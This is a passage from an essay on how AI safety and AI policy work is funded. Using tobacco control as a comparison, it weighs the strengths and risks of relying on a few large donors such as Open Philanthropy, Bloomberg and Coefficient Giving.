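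The essay also mentions opposing forces, including government institutes that study AI safety and foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan. Researchers can test its prediction by comparing how much Anthropic's employees give to groups that support the company's policies and to groups that oppose those policies.

### The case for a few large donors

A single rich donor can act before a cause is popular. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety years before most politicians took an interest in it, and one gift from Bloomberg in 2006 more than doubled the money for tobacco control in developing countries. Waiting for thousands of small donors would have meant doing much less in the meantime. As Adelstein argued, some wealthy people taking a risk seriously is no reason to dismiss that risk.

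Large donors can also be patient. Tobacco laws took many years to win, and Bloomberg has repeatedly renewed his support since 2006. A group that has to raise its whole budget every year may prefer campaigns it can win quickly. But a donor's patience depends on its priorities staying the same, and RWJF's priorities changed.

A dominant funder can still be slow to act. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that work. If Coefficient had been the only funder, its mistake would have delayed the whole field.

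MPOWER worked as tobacco control's shared list of goals because most of its six measures had good evidence behind them. For AI policy, Coefficient has chosen to advise other donors on their own giving instead of combining all the money in one fund. It argues that a conservative group benefits from conservative donors and a European group from European ones. This makes a joint campaign harder to organize, but if one donor guesses wrong about the best policy, the others are less likely to make the same mistake.
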